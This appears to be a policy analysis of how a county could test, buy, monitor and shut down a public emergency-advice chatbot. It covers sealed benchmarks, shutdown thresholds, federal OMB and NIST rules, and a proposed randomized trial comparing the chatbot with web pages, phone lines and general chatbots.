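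**Understanding.** A label saying that AI can make mistakes is poor evidence for this sub-claim. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied how such warnings affect trust and people's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot, but not whether they relied on it at the right times. It also acknowledges that its findings may not apply to people with lower digital or health literacy, who may be most at risk. The county needs a trial that recruits at libraries and senior centers as well as online.

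A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the chatbot's answers are safe, especially in the first months, because someone who gets sick after drinking contaminated water may blame the flood and never think of the chatbot. Planted errors show whether reviewers catch bad answers in the logs. The county can also ask 911 dispatchers and the poison center to report any caller who mentions AI advice.

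Whoever writes an assurance case usually wants the tool released, so the county should pay someone with no stake in the launch to write the case against release, and should publish both. The small team that tested Ask CAL FIRE with questions it expected the public to ask could not have done that job.

### Controls after release

The county should fix the model version in its contract and require notice before any change, because a newer model can be less safe. On Li and colleagues' dangerous medical queries, a later OpenAI model gave more unsafe responses than an earlier one, and extra medical training made some open models much worse. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the county also needs the right to test the replacement before the switch.

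Staff need to run the full sealed test after any change to the model, the system prompt or the search software, because such a change can affect any answer. When an agency page changes, they can retest only the questions that depend on it. Running the same 50 questions every night also helps catch changes the supplier didn't announce.

Experts should read a random sample of the logs after software has removed names and addresses. The county has to decide how long to keep them, because a question about someone's insulin is sensitive but may also be a public record. For federal agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how to decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. A county has to follow its state's law instead.

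Every answer needs a button for reporting errors, and the reports must go to a named owner who has the authority to switch the tool off at any hour without calling a meeting. The owner shouldn't be the person who runs the emergency operations center, because that person will be busiest when the chatbot matters most.

A rule that shuts down the whole tool after one critical error would shut it down almost every month, even if the tool's error rate were within the target. Suppose experts read 100 random answers a day, or 3,000 a month, and the true rate of critical errors is exactly 0.1%, the highest the target allows. They would find three a month on average, with a 95% chance of finding at least one.

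| Shut down the whole tool after | Chance of this in a month, if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 critical error | 95% |
| 4 critical errors | 35% |
| 7 critical errors | 3% |

A two-part rule works better. After one confirmed critical error, the owner switches that topic to approved text until the developer has fixed it. After four such errors in a month, the owner switches off the whole chatbot. This will sometimes be unnecessary, but it does little harm if the web pages and phone line still work. One confirmed case of false reassurance about an evacuation order should also be enough to switch off the whole chatbot, because it was never supposed to address evacuation orders.

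Storms also take down the networks that the chatbot needs. If the model is unreachable, the software should show a notice and the approved answers, which a phone can store in advance. It should also wait until an answer is complete before showing it. "Add 8 drops per gallon" is dangerous if the connection fails before the warning about fuel arrives. Staff can test this by disconnecting the model during a drill. The approved answers also make it easier for the owner to switch the chatbot off, because residents can still use them.

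### What federal rules require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its main memo is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21. For high-impact AI, it requires agencies to:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- write an impact assessment that covers the effects of using and of not using AI
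- have someone in the agency who didn't work on the system review that assessment, and have a named person sign to accept the risk
- monitor the system for problems and for changes in how people use it
- train the operators, provide human oversight and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe
- offer human review and appeals, and take feedback from the public, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and that officer can also waive individual requirements in writing. The memo sets no maximum error rate. It also doesn't mention trials like Bean and colleagues', though they seem to be the only way for an agency to learn about real-world outcomes before launch.

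Whether a FEMA preparedness chatbot would be high-impact depends on whose decisions count. The memo presumes that safety-critical functions of emergency services are high-impact, but only where the AI is a principal basis for "an agency decision or action." A footnote describes the general definition in similar terms. An agency could argue that a resident who decides to drink the water isn't taking an agency action. The opposing argument, which fits the memo's purpose better, is that giving advice in the agency's name is itself an agency action and that the tool is meant to affect safety.

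Agencies sometimes read the category narrowly. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office concluded that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside it.

M-25-21 was apparently still in force in mid-2026, since the White House list of OMB memos through June 24 showed no replacement. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added terms for buying language models, and agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Contracts must address truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which suits questions like how much bleach to use. Agencies must also ask for documents such as a summary of the model's known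 risks and test scores, and they may ask for more if the public will use the tool. These documents describe the model in general, so they don't establish that a particular chatbot gives safe advice about floods.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has its own AI purchasing rules. They took effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) describes relief among people who had commented on earlier drafts, along with worries about how the rules will work in practice.

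The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI risk management framework, which PolicyRisk lists as voluntary. The framework groups the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A 2024 companion profile for generative AI lists "confabulation," meaning confidently stated false content, as a risk. A county could use both documents as a checklist, but it would still have to choose its own tests and pass marks.

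None of these federal documents binds a county that buys its own chatbot, though state law may impose similar duties. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* notes that the OMB memo applies primarily to government rather than the private sector. A company that offers emergency advice directly to the public is subject to more general law, such as the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and may be sued over injuries. These remedies mostly apply after someone has been hurt or misled. A county's most direct control is its contract, because it can require fixed versions, access to logs and cooperation with tests before anyone uses the tool.

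### Wrong answers, missing answers and the alternatives

The case against releasing an imperfect tool is that its errors reach many people at once and carry the county's name. A resident who would double-check a general chatbot may follow the county's without checking. The case for releasing it is that people in trouble will act even without it. If the phone line is busy and the web page is a 40-page PDF, they may guess, ask a neighbor or use a general chatbot that nobody has tested for local conditions.

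Suppose 1,000 residents have an urgent question during a storm, when operators can take only 200 of the calls. In this invented example, 1% of people who reach a trained operator still do something dangerous, compared with 2% of those who use the chatbot and 5% of those who get no answer.

| | People who do something dangerous, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Quiet week, phone line only | 10 |
| Quiet week, chatbot replaces the phone line | 20 |
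| Storm, phone line only | 42 |
| Storm, chatbot for the 800 who can't get through | 18 |
| Storm, chatbot replaces the phone line | 20 |

The chatbot doubles the harm in a quiet week and more than halves it in a storm, so the county can't decide whether to release it from its error rate alone. In this example, the county should release the chatbot as an extra service but keep the operators. If it cut the phone line to pay for the chatbot, most of the added harm would come in quiet weeks, when people are paying less attention.

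Real rates have to come from a comparison. Medicine has some evidence on the existing options, but the results vary widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that the accuracy of symptom-checking apps ranged from 11.5% to about 90%. A county can't learn from figures like these how well its own web pages perform, so it has to test them.

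A useful trial would give residents the same situations and randomly assign them to one of four options:

1. the county's chatbot
2. the existing web pages and phone line, including realistic waiting times
3. a general chatbot
4. a rewritten web page that costs about as much as the chatbot

The comparison includes a general chatbot because many residents already have one, and it may be better than the specialized tool. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in which general models beat two specialized medical products on all three benchmarks. Including the rewritten page makes the comparison fairer, because almost anything would do better than a bad web page. A county that compares its chatbot only with the bad page may spend money on AI when editing the page would have been enough.

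The trial's main outcome should be what people decide to do and how long they take. The trial needs about 390 people in each of four groups, or roughly 1,560 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% in the share who choose a safe action. That total is a little more than Bean and colleagues recruited, but far too few to measure rare critical errors, which must still be measured with the sealed benchmark.

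If the chatbot group does no better than the group with the rewritten page, the county should publish the page, which is easier to check and keeps working when the model is down. If the chatbot helps only when the phone line is full, the county can offer it to callers on hold. If the chatbot group does better whether or not the line is full, the county still needs to know whether that holds for the people who struggled most with the old pages, and it can tell only if it recruited enough of them.
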